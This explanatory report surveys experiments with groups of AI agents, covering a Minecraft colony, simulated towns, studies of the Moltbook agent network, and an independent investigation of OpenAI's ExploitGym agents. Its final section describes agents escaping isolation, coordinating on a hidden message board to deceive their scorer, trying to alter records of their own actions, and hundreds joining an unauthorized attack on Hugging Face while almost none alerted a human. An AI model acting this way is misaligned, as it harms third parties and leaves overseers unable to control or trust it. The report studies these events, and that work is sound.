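In the project *Agents in Games*, the start-up investor Y Combinator and Olam Labs, which builds test environments for groups of agents, also used Minecraft, but with a much newer model. They gave 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilization and did not appoint a leader. Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down nearly every tree in reach.

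They also soon had a leader, without any discussion or vote. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, whose name came first in the directory. Ada received 616 of the colony's roughly 5,900 messages and drafted a settlement plan, and others began to ask its permission before they acted. The most likely explanation is that the agents, being similar copies, picked the same name from the same list, and that Ada gained its authority through the messages that followed.

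Monsters killed agents 22 times on the first night and 34 times in all. The agents came back to life without their equipment. After the third night, Ada told them to stop digging and exploring and to wait in closed, lighted shelters. Food then ran short, and agents took up new jobs as fishers, cooks, couriers and keepers of the stores. Playground.ru's *Ученые поручили 50 агентам ИИ построить цивилизацию в Minecraft* reports that when one agent ate bread that another had thrown to a companion, the group investigated for three minutes. It then ruled that agents could exchange food only through labeled chests with an inventory. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* also reports the best-known episode, in which four agents took 11 minutes to appoint a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of bone meal on one block of wheat.

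The colony shows two of the signs of group agency more clearly than most laboratory groups do. Agents took up jobs because the group needed them, and they made a rule in response to something a member had done. The overall aim came from the prompt. It is less clear that procedure kept the colony from thriving. Fear of monsters and the order to stay inside could have done so on their own, and there was no colony with fewer rules for comparison.

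The project also set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol agents against teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents. In the strategy game Mindustry, the GPT team won six of seven matches. The researchers thought the GPT team acted more like a hive, while the Claude team had a single leader and made decisions democratically. The matches don't show which form of organization works better, because the teams ran on different models and two equally good teams would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in eight.

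### Five towns in Emergence World

Emergence AI, a New York company, designed and ran Emergence World and published the results, so the figures are the company's own. Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026) describes five identical towns of ten agents each, which ran for up to 15 days. The agents had jobs, personalities, more than 120 tools and a short constitution that they could amend by vote. They had to earn credits to stay alive. One town ran on Claude, one each on GPT-5 Mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, and the fifth on a mixture of all four.

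| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors | Lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 10 | 15 days |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | 0 | 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 days |

The GPT agents discussed plans for cooperation and ran out of credits. The Claude agents voted yes 98 percent of the time, which could mean that they agreed after deliberation or that ten copies of one model tend to favor the same proposals. The amount of crime does not explain why the Grok town collapsed and everyone in it died, because the Grok and Gemini towns both had about 46 crimes a day and everyone in the Gemini town survived.

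Claude agents committed no crimes in a town of their own, but turned to theft and intimidation in the mixed town. If this held up over many runs, it would mean that how a model behaves among its own copies is a poor guide to how it behaves among other models. But there was only one town of each kind, so a few early events could also explain the difference.

### Realism, control and the choice of episodes

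The main advantage of these environments is that agents can do things nobody listed in advance. A player in a public-goods game can only contribute or hold back, whereas the agents on Anthropic's server could invent a tournament. Slow-building effects, such as a food shortage caused by an order to stay indoors, can also appear.

The disadvantage is that each world gives very little data. Its agents influence each other from the start, so a colony of 50 counts as one observation, not 50. The designers also decide what can go wrong. Origo's *Elszabadult az MI* (2026) notes that Emergence AI had built theft and arson into the world as possible actions. A count of crimes therefore depends partly on how many kinds of crime the designers made possible.

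Observers then select striking episodes to report, and these don't show how often such things happen. The dispute over the fertilizer took up 44 agent-minutes (four agents for 11 minutes) out of 9,000, or about 0.5%. In the mixed town of Emergence World, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own expulsion, and Huxiu's article compares this to the philosophy of Albert Camus.

Counting results over many runs is more informative than describing a single run. *The Crowd in the Machine* cites Silo-Bench, a set of tasks that agents can solve only by pooling the information each one holds. In more than 1,600 runs, the agents communicated actively but often failed to combine what they had shared into a correct joint answer. On the hardest tasks, groups of 50 or more agents never succeeded.

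## Observational studies of Moltbook, a social network for agents

Unlike the simulated worlds, Moltbook is a public website, where AI agents post, comment and vote while people can only watch. It opened in late January 2026, and thousands of owners have sent agents there, each owner giving their own instructions. Within days, screenshots spread of agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion and declared hostility toward humanity. Researchers have since collected up to eight months of posts, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Depending on the paper, the agents behave much like people on a forum, ignore each other, or enforce norms on each other.

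### How an agent joins and keeps posting

Moltbook works like the discussion site Reddit. Agents post in topical communities called submolts, where other agents vote on posts, comment on them and reply to comments. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays active on the owner's computer and connects a language model to tools and messaging services.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how an agent joins Moltbook. The agent reads an instruction file from Moltbook's website and registers with a single request, and its owner then confirms the account by email and with a post on X. The file also has instructions for adding Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a checklist that OpenClaw runs at regular intervals. From then on, the agent downloads a second file from Moltbook every 30 minutes and follows the steps in it, such as checking the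 feed, commenting or writing a post. Because a timer triggers these visits, they are not evidence that the agent is interested in other agents.

Owners can also write files that set their agent's personality and rules. These files stay on the owner's computer, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so researchers can read an agent's posts but not its prompt.

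Moltbook grew very fast and then shrank. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from 184,909 agents between the launch and October 6, 2026. About 124,000 agents were active in the busiest week, but that number has since fallen by more than 90%. Only a few dozen new agents now start posting each day.

Exame's *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026) reports that Meta bought Moltbook in March. On October 1, the site listed 2.92 million registered agents, but only 7.3 percent of them as verified and linked to a person. In Exame's samples of posts, ten accounts wrote 52 percent of the posts from June to September, up from 6 percent in the first phase. Between the same periods, the share of posts with words about consciousness and existence fell from 5.4 to 1.1 percent, while the share about agent engineering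 rose from 15.7 to 27.6 percent. Moltbook still had about 10,000 posts a day in the autumn, but far fewer agents were writing than at the launch.

### The statistics of a human forum

De Marzo and colleagues repeated measurements that other researchers had made on Reddit and Twitter. As on those sites, most posts get little attention and a few get an enormous amount. Among posts with at least 100 comments, the number with exactly *n* comments falls roughly as *n*^(−2.22), so posts with 1,000 comments are about 170 times rarer than posts with 100. On Reddit the exponent is between 1.7 and 1.9, so posts with 1,000 comments are only 50 to 80 times rarer. Attention also fades in a familiar way, with a discussion's growth rate roughly inversely proportional to the post's age.

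On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it has only about six times as many. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether downvotes, the author's standing, an early plateau in votes or contentious topics could explain the gap, and none did. Moltbook's discussions also grow more in width than in depth. When a post has ten times as many comments, its longest chain of replies is only about 1.3 times as long.

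The human-like statistics exclude 33,578 posts that spam programs had flooded with comments. Those posts are 0.8 percent of the total but hold about half of all the stored comments.

Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, mapped the site's first three and a half days as a network, with an arrow from each agent to every agent it had replied to. Almost all the agents were connected, any two of them were on average 2.91 steps apart, and an agent's contacts had often replied to each other too. Networks like this, known as small worlds, are common among people. But Holtz stresses that small worlds and very uneven activity also occur in systems that are not social, so he also examined the content of the conversations.

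### Conversations without relationships

In Holtz's data, 93.5 percent of comments received no reply. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who collected 1.3 million posts from the first 40 days, found that 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads. On Reddit, authors take part in roughly 30 to 40 percent of the threads they start. Half of the first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds. In 64.6 percent of cases, a comment did not support, dispute or extend what the post above it had claimed.

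A more direct measure of relationships is reciprocity, the share of links that run in both directions, meaning that each agent has replied to the other at least once. Holtz measured it, as did Zerhoudi and colleagues, Ning Li (2026) in *The Moltbook Illusion*, and Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) in *MoltNet*.

| Study | Data from launch to | Agents | Comments | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
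| Holtz | January 31 | 6,159 | 115,031 | 19.7% |
| Ning Li | February 10 | 55,932 | 447,043 | 1.1% |
| Feng and colleagues | February 28 | 148,335 | 3.2 million | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | March 9 | 120,811 (authors of posts) | 6.7 million | 3.3% |

All four reciprocity figures in the table are below the 20 to 70 percent that these papers cite for human networks. Some of the variation among them comes from differences in the data. Ning Li had only 11.6 percent of the comments from the period, and a link counts as reciprocal only if the data contain both directions. A random sample of a tenth of all links would show about a tenth of the true reciprocity, so the figure of 1.1 percent is probably too low. Holtz's figure may be higher because agents were more sociable at the start, or just because the population was small and the same agents met more often.

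The human-like statistics can arise even if no agent remembers another, answers a reply or comes back. Suppose that each arriving agent leaves one comment, and that a post's chance of getting it is proportional to the number of comments it already has. A post with 20 comments is then twice as likely as a post with 10 to get the next one, so early leads grow and a few posts end up with most of the comments. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, show that simple copying reproduces a similarly uneven distribution among agents on a public wiki.

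Moltbook's software probably adds to the resemblance, because it ranks and displays posts much as Reddit does. Ning Li reports that 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents happened under new posts with few votes, which an agent would come across in its feed. Attention on Moltbook can therefore build up and fade as it does among people, even when the agents have hardly any lasting relationships.

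### Whether agents influence one another

Agents that never talk for long could still learn from each other by reading. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested this on 290,251 posts from the first two weeks. A program turned each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers. For every ten posts by an agent, the researchers picked out the three with the most votes and the three with the fewest, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts moved toward the popular ones:

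progress = [ *d*(next, unpopular) − *d*(current, unpopular) ] − [ *d*(next, popular) − *d*(current, popular) ]

Here *d* is the distance in meaning between two sets of posts. The result is positive if the agent moves away from what others disliked and toward what they liked. The researchers then shuffled the votes among the ten posts and recalculated the result. The real and shuffled results were almost the same, and both centered on zero. Commenting on a post had no measurable effect either. An agent's next 20 posts were no closer to that post than its previous 20 had been, and the same was true for posts from the same day that it had not commented on.

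Li and colleagues found no lasting leaders, as the most influential agents changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential accounts or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations. The lack of answers is weak evidence, since few agents may have seen the questions.

The comparison with shuffled votes is much stronger. Like Riedl's scrambled guesses, the shuffled votes provide a baseline, which shows what the measure would look like if the votes made no difference. The result is still better evidence about Moltbook than about language models. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions, although OpenClaw offers optional memory files, and an agent that does not store its votes cannot learn from them. Agents do adjust to their partners almost at once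 in the naming game, where the prompt contains the last five rounds.

Feng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They compared what 9,214 agents wrote before and after their most upvoted post, and found that 71 percent wrote posts afterward that had less to do with the persona in their profile. But they also report that agents drift from their personas over time anyway, and they did not compare the change with shuffled votes. A flood of near-identical posts about a crypto token peaked on February 9, and this would also make later posts less like anyone's persona. The shuffled test is better evidence, so the claim about rewards is weakly supported.

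Their finding that conflict is contagious has a similar weakness. Under hostile posts, 13.7 percent of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6 percent under other posts. The commenters may have picked up the tone from each other, or the topic may have provoked each of them separately.

### Norms and complaints about spam

A norm is a rule that group members expect one another to follow and may enforce. Feng and colleagues looked for norms in the 189 submolts that had at least 100 posts. They used a program to group the posts in each submolt by meaning, then used a language model to judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a clear shared norm. By the model's judgments, 130 of the submolts had at least one such group.

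The researchers checked this judge on posts that create crypto tokens. Under a scheme called mbc-20, agents create tokens by publishing a short piece of code in a fixed format. Such posts make up 57.2 percent of the dataset, with 356,389 on February 9 alone. (Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data come from a different crawl, describe a surge of about 149,000 posts a day on February 11 and 12, so the timing is uncertain.) The judge's labels agreed almost perfectly with the code, but this was an easy test because a simple program can recognize the format. Passing it does not show that the judge can tell a norm from a template that one owner gave to many accounts.

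The evidence for enforcement comes from how agents reacted to the flood. Token posts appeared in 47 of 160 submolts that had nothing to do with tokens. One agent objected that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Feng and colleagues found 305 complaints among 886 distinct posts that discussed the scheme, some from submolts the flood had not reached.

The complaints show that agents will object to disruption in public, which the agents in the naming game had no way to do. But the complaints were few compared with the roughly 447,000 posts that were not about minting tokens, and the study does not measure whether they led any agent to stop minting. One test would be to show a single agent a feed full of code and ask it to write a post. If it also complained, a group norm would not be needed to explain the complaints on Moltbook. The recurring formats are well documented, but the claim that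 agents "actively enforce" norms goes beyond this evidence.

### Telling human-directed posts from autonomous ones

Screenshots of agents' posts made Moltbook famous, but it is unclear whether the agents wrote those posts unprompted. An owner can tell an agent to post something at any time. In Moltbook's first days, a security flaw also let people post as any agent.

Ning Li tries to use timing to distinguish agents that post autonomously from those prompted by people. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while human prompts should make the intervals irregular. Li measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 21 hours give more than 1.4. Li counts agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above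 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were classed as autonomous and 54.8 percent as human-influenced. Li could not classify 82 percent of all authors because they had posted fewer than five times.

The method probably misses many autonomous agents, because an agent does not have to post every time it wakes up. If it posts with probability *p* at each heartbeat, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three out of four heartbeats. An agent that posts at one in ten scores 0.95 without any human involvement. Interruptions raise the score further. For instance, twenty gaps of 4 hours and one of 68 hours give about 1.9. The method can also count an agent as autonomous when a person dictates every word it posts, as long as it posts on a regular schedule.

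Ning Li uses a shutdown to validate the method. Moltbook went offline on January 31 because of the security flaw, and when it returned on February 3, owners had to reconnect their agents. (Li says the site was down for 44 hours, but the times given in the paper are 68 hours apart.) In the first six hours, 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as confirmation that human-directed agents came back first. Elsewhere, Li says that agents with regular timing resumed before human operators did. Since every agent needed its owner to log it in again, neither order would show which agents were acting on their own.

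The paper also traces six themes to the first account that mentioned them, and compares how common they were before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall after the shutdown | Origin according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
| "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans | irregular | 2.9-fold | human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | irregular | 2.5-fold | human |
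| Hostility to humans | in between | 7.2-fold | human |
| "My human" as a name for the owner | not classified | 3.9-fold | platform's instructions |
| Secret languages | not classified | 1.6-fold | unclear |

None of the six began with an agent that was clearly autonomous by this measure. That is a good reason not to cite them as spontaneous inventions, but it does not prove that people wrote them, because most agents with enough posts to classify were not clearly autonomous either. The first account to use a word also did not necessarily cause the thousands of later posts that contain it. A fall after the shutdown does not show human prompting, because the phrase "my human" came from the platform and fell further than the religion did.

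Ning Li's paper is most convincing on the origin of the phrase "my human". Holtz had found the phrase in about 9 percent of messages and thought it had emerged as a cultural norm. Li found that the suggested posts in Moltbook's instruction file included "share something you helped your human with today" and starting a discussion about life as an agent. The second suggestion may account for some of the posts about consciousness. Agents can appear to share a culture when each is responding to the same suggestion.

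*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that owners determine what an agent believes and which topics it discusses, making it more like a programmable persona than an independent actor. But Feng and colleagues found that agents' posts matched their own personas only slightly more often than chance. They set a similarity threshold that 5 percent of random post-persona pairs exceed, and 5.8 percent of posts exceeded it when paired with the agent's own persona. Either the public profiles differ from the private instructions, or the instructions control topics less than one would expect.

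Asking the owners is more direct. The interviewers in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) went through owners' recent posts with them and asked whether they had changed how they guide their agents. Interviews can reach only a few owners, but they could be combined with logs of those owners' prompts to provide the known cases that a timing-based test needs.

### Duplicate accounts and the missing control group

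The number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of independent participants. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered at the time, an average of 88 each. Agents with the same owner may share a model and instructions, so one person's decision can produce a hundred similar posts. De Marzo and colleagues are surely right that there is too much activity for people to be directing each interaction, but one person can direct thousands of posts with a single script or configuration file.

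Some accounts were almost certainly scripts. Ning Li identified four that wrote 32 percent of the comments collected by February 5, nearly all in one day. When two of them commented on the same post, the typical gap was 12 seconds. Two of the four were also the busiest commenters in the data of Li and colleagues, where they wrote about 18 percent of all comments. The finding that commenting does not change what an agent writes may therefore partly reflect scripts that never read what they commented on. The result on votes is less affected because it depends on an agent's posts, not its comments.

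Observational studies cannot isolate the effects of contact between agents on Moltbook, because nobody can rerun the site without it. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) compares Moltbook comments with those of people on Reddit and finds that the Moltbook comments are less toxic and twice as long, at 68 words against 34. But the topics were not matched, and a comparison with people cannot show how contact affects agents. Testing that would require the same agents with the same instructions, some reading the real feed and others reading posts from a site where nobody can reply. A laboratory could do this with a few hundred OpenClaw agents on a private copy of Moltbook.

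Changes to the instructions Moltbook gives its agents are the closest thing to an experiment on the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instruction files to identify six changes in the first 40 days. Rate limits and content filters changed behavior immediately. Advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist, and the number of posts per day halved after the checklist was redesigned in March. No group of agents kept the old instructions for comparison, but the suddenness of the shifts is still good evidence that the operator caused them. A change across the whole population can therefore look like collective behavior when each agent is separately following the same new instructions.

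Low reciprocity and shallow threads are the findings least weakened by these doubts, because four datasets with different gaps agree on them. However, both may reflect the checklist as much as the agents themselves. An instruction to go back and answer replies could increase reciprocity and thread depth within a day, even if the agents were otherwise unchanged.

### Little sign of a common aim

The token flood is the best candidate for something the agents pursued together. Li and colleagues describe token minting as spontaneous and take it as evidence that agents can coordinate quickly on a large scale when there is an incentive. But an agent that publishes a token post is trying to obtain tokens for its own account, which requires no shared plan. Hundreds of thousands of such posts can add up to a flood without coordination, just as separate web crawlers can together overload a site. A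 few people running scripts could also have produced many of the posts.

The complaints are closer to correcting members who deviate. They would be stronger evidence of this if other agents had changed their behavior in response, or if the complainers had worked together to keep the token posts out.

The population also shows little continuity. Of 629 agents that Ning Li classified as autonomous in the first days, 474 posted nothing in the later period. Crustafarianism has almost disappeared. Exame found references to it in 16.7 percent of early posts and 0.7 percent of recent ones. Ning Li's search found an early share of only 0.5 percent, so the measured level depends heavily on the keywords and the sample. The share fell in both analyses.

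Moltbook is a weak test of whether agents can form a common aim, because nothing on the site required them to work together. Its agents had different owners, little memory of one another and a checklist of instructions to browse and post. By contrast, the agents that shared a message board during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 had a common task.

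## The investigation of the OpenAI agents' message board in July 2026

On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. By July 13, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a common message board, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents also bypassed their isolation, tried to deceive the scorer (the program that would grade their work), and tried to alter the records of their own actions.

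These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The reports describe coordinators, conventions and rules that no prompt had specified, and agents that worked on projects that did not help with their own tasks.

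### The investigators' evidence

Researchers who study Moltbook can read agents' posts but not the reasoning behind them. The three investigators had both the board's messages and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts record an agent's actions and its chain of thought, which is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it acts. Using the transcripts, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages drawn at random from the board to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

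The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents used about $400,000 of free computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. METR also warns that the analysis agents tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have made the board look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models on the board, and METR cannot rule out that it misled the investigators, though they noticed no case of this.

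Two of the automated searches looked for large joint projects and team structures, but the investigators did not have time to read much of the output. The evidence on how the board was organized therefore consists of rough counts by a language model and episodes that the model selected. These episodes do not show how common such behavior was.

OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered, and it agreed on seven questions with METR. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says that it removed nothing important to the conclusions without a note in the text. METR took no payment. It admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, which is the most serious gap for judging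 whether the behavior was emergent.

### From a request for help to a common project

ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to attack through the specified flaw. The impossible tasks were included by accident, because it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is usable. Some agents given these tasks had budgets large enough to run for days, and they kept looking for another way to pass. One of them, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, found late on July 8 that it could leave short messages where other agents would see them. It posted a request for ideas.

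Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The request was a string of abbreviations that would mean little to an outsider, but the other agents seemed to understand such messages at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board." PHASEONE10841 apparently did not realize that it had prompted the others to write, and concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. This was partly true, because other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier.

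The agents had different tasks but the same scorer, so a general way to cheat would help every agent whose task was impossible. They had this common interest before they exchanged any messages. Within hours, they had worked out which answers the scorer expected. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its answer. They thought that merely seeing the answer "poisoned" an agent, because the scorer would find this in its transcript and fail it.

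OpenAI had not implemented any such check. As far as METR could tell, the agents could have gotten a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had. Hundreds of them instead spent days working on ways to deceive the nonexistent check, and they did not find the general cheat they wanted in the period METR studied.

The false belief was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so it could not report back that the answer had passed. In the experiments of Xie and colleagues, agents almost never dropped a false claim once they had accepted it. The agents on the board also lacked the evidence that would have refuted the belief. This was only partly an error cascade, because any agent that read the same paper might have drawn the same conclusion alone.

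### A coordinator and its delegates

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. METR, which had to leave out part of the agent's name, calls it PHASEONE[big]. It introduced itself and asked for notes. PHASEONE10841 decided that the newcomer could take over the research and posted a file of findings and unfinished projects for it. No other agent voted on this or appointed PHASEONE[big] to any role.

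PHASEONE[big] wrote in its chain of thought that it should build a way to delegate instead of owning everything itself. It pursued three general approaches to deceiving the scorer and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed on parts of the work. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and that its share was closer to 20 percent on July 9 and 5 percent by July 11. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent, but even 15 percent is a large share for one agent among 1,200 to reach.

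In one project, work passed from a coordinator to a project owner, then to a volunteer and its helpers, each with a different job. On July 9, several agents tried an experiment that could reveal something about the scorer, but interest faded. The coordinator, PHASEONE[big], revived the project, put a series of agents in charge of it, and told them to recruit volunteers that were near the end of their budgets. Many attempts failed on July 10. Early on July 11, about half a dozen agents helped one volunteer prepare, and its experiment produced a single useful detail.

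Unlike the subagents in Anthropic's research team, the agents on the board had their own tasks and could have ignored PHASEONE[big]. PHASEONE[big] became a leader without being elected, as Ada did in the Minecraft colony, but it also had the board founder's notes and enough budget to use them.

Agents used the board mostly to exchange findings, though in parts of it some agents directed others' work. Ninety percent of assignments came from other agents, but assignments were a small part of the traffic. About half of the messages and files that METR could classify shared information or ideas, a quarter were questions or requests, and about 5 percent were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to stop.

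Agents sometimes spread mistakes through the message board. Their machines occasionally reset, and some agents tried to predict the next reset. One saw two large waves of resets, assumed that the interval between them would repeat, and persuaded others to hurry their plans. No wave came at the predicted time. In another case, agents quickly showed that a similar forecast was wrong. METR does not say how often agents on the board corrected errors and how often they acted on them.

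### Two inventions of the mailbox

At first, agents posted nearly everything in one long list. On the evening of July 9, an agent noted that the list had become very large and announced a folder it had created for messages to itself, but nobody ever wrote to that folder.

About five hours later, an agent called 23619E ran into the same clutter and had the same idea. In its chain of thought, it described the mailbox as a new convention it might introduce, so METR believes it did not know about the earlier one. A few minutes later, it tried to write to the mailbox of another agent with the same task, found there was none, and went back to the main list. The other agent later wrote to 23619E's mailbox and opened its own.

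The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after 23619E's invention. An agent looked into a third agent's mailbox and wrote that it would use "this new convention" because its own mailbox would be easier to search than the full list. By July 13, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

Two copies of a model may have responded to the same clutter with the same solution because they share habits. Shared habits do not explain the later case, in which an agent adopted the mailbox after seeing another agent's. That agent wrote down where it got the idea, whereas researchers had to infer such influence in the naming game from the probabilities of different choices. The mailbox also had a practical use, so its spread is less surprising than agreement on an arbitrary letter.

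### How agents kept and broke their own rules

The agents also developed rules for shared work. HOLD meant that others should leave something alone, VETO blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was in charge of a task or file.

In one team, only agent B was supposed to write to a particular shared location. The team's file disappeared from it, and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It looked up a similar situation, in which agent C had waited for a while and then acted, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown and restored the file when no one vetoed the plan. When B came back, it thanked D for taking over.

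Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and planned to restore the work and post a VETO. A third noticed that many agents were violating a hold and decided to keep to it anyway.

These cases are closer to norms than anything on Moltbook, because the agents appealed to rules the group had made and sometimes followed them when others did not. METR says the rules worked to varying degrees, but it did not measure how often agents complied.

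A veto could also restrain the group. One agent considered writing to a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access to something), and the first agent dropped the plan. The objection seems to have come from the model's own idea of acceptable conduct, but the board's procedure allowed it to stop the plan. The restraint was limited, since the agents were at the time using a computer system they had broken into.

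On July 13, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Within about half an hour, an agent called CDA23 introduced digital signatures, which let others check that messages came from the same sender. Eighteen more agents adopted them in the next two and a half hours, and the 19 sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

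### Why agents risked their own tasks

Some experiments could make an agent fail its own task, and the result would be useful only to the agents still running afterward. Early on July 9, an agent called 53927 volunteered for a test that might permanently crash its machine. It never reported back. Within about ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents recruiting others for experiments could be insistent. An agent called KAM1196A promised to take part in a risky experiment, reasoning that "We should obey collective," but then tried to delay by two hours. Another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that KAM1196A was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A doubted whether it should give up its remaining budget but decided to keep its promise. METR is not certain that it went through with the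 experiment.

The argument about poisoning makes the sacrifices less remarkable, because an agent that believes its task is lost gives up little by helping others. One agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run early after reasoning that the value of continuing was "maybe already near zero".

Agents with more to lose could be less generous. Agent 49903, which had first proposed the experiment about the scorer, prepared to run a version of it at the end of its own task. It estimated that the experiment might carry a risk of more than 20 percent and would help in less than 5 percent of cases, so it removed its preparations minutes before submitting.

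Still, METR noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing, and many agents posted findings that could not help with their own tasks. By contrast, some of OpenAI's early reasoning models free-rode in the public-goods game. But an agent that shares a finding still has it and uses only a little of its budget, whereas a player in the game loses the tokens it gives away. Sharing is therefore weaker evidence of concern for the group than the risky experiments are.

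The agents might also have treated requests on the board as instructions, a possibility METR mentions, since language models learn to follow instructions in the text they read. An agent that writes about obeying the collective may value the collective, or it may be following the latest order it has read. The chain of thought alone is not enough to tell which, and nobody edited the agents' reasoning to see whether they would act differently, a test Fish and colleagues ran on pricing agents.

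### How the board joined the attack

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same work, says the attack grew out of the agents' efforts to help each other cheat. The attack began on July 9, when PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone could get into a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. The next day, an agent called 38148c found a way to log in, but progress was slow.

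Early on July 11, an agent called 38148c gained access to internal data. A second agent reproduced the result and posted it for everyone. A third, MARB051, dropped its own project, raised an alarm and opened a place on the board for organizing the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, the share taking part then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. At least 480 of them therefore joined, some perhaps only briefly.

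The attack had its own coordinators, agents called JAN183411 and LILY. JAN183411 made the next advance that afternoon, and the two then assigned other agents to separate "lanes" of the work. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments but was not a main coordinator. Leadership on the board apparently went to whichever agent had the most useful results or the most time for a given project.

The investigators had their analysis agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

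| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or the division of labor | 25 |
| To reset the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help peers or the collective | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents joined because they thought the attack might help with a problem they all had, and only a quarter joined because of an assignment. In that case, one agent with a discovery could redirect hundreds of others without giving orders, because they all had the same goal.

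Conformity, which De Marzo and colleagues had tested only on harmless choices, may have contributed. One agent on the board noted that the attack was outside the scope of its task but gave its peers' behavior as a reason to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One such note does not show how common this reasoning was, and some agents did not need the example of others. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent in a training run used somebody else's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file, apparently without encouragement from others.

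Many agents recognized that the attack was wrong or out of scope, but this rarely changed what they did. One refused to take part, and another avoided steps that would have damaged Hugging Face's systems. In all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none did so. Some raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

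### After the coordinators stopped

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped by early that morning. METR does not know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the attack then fell sharply.

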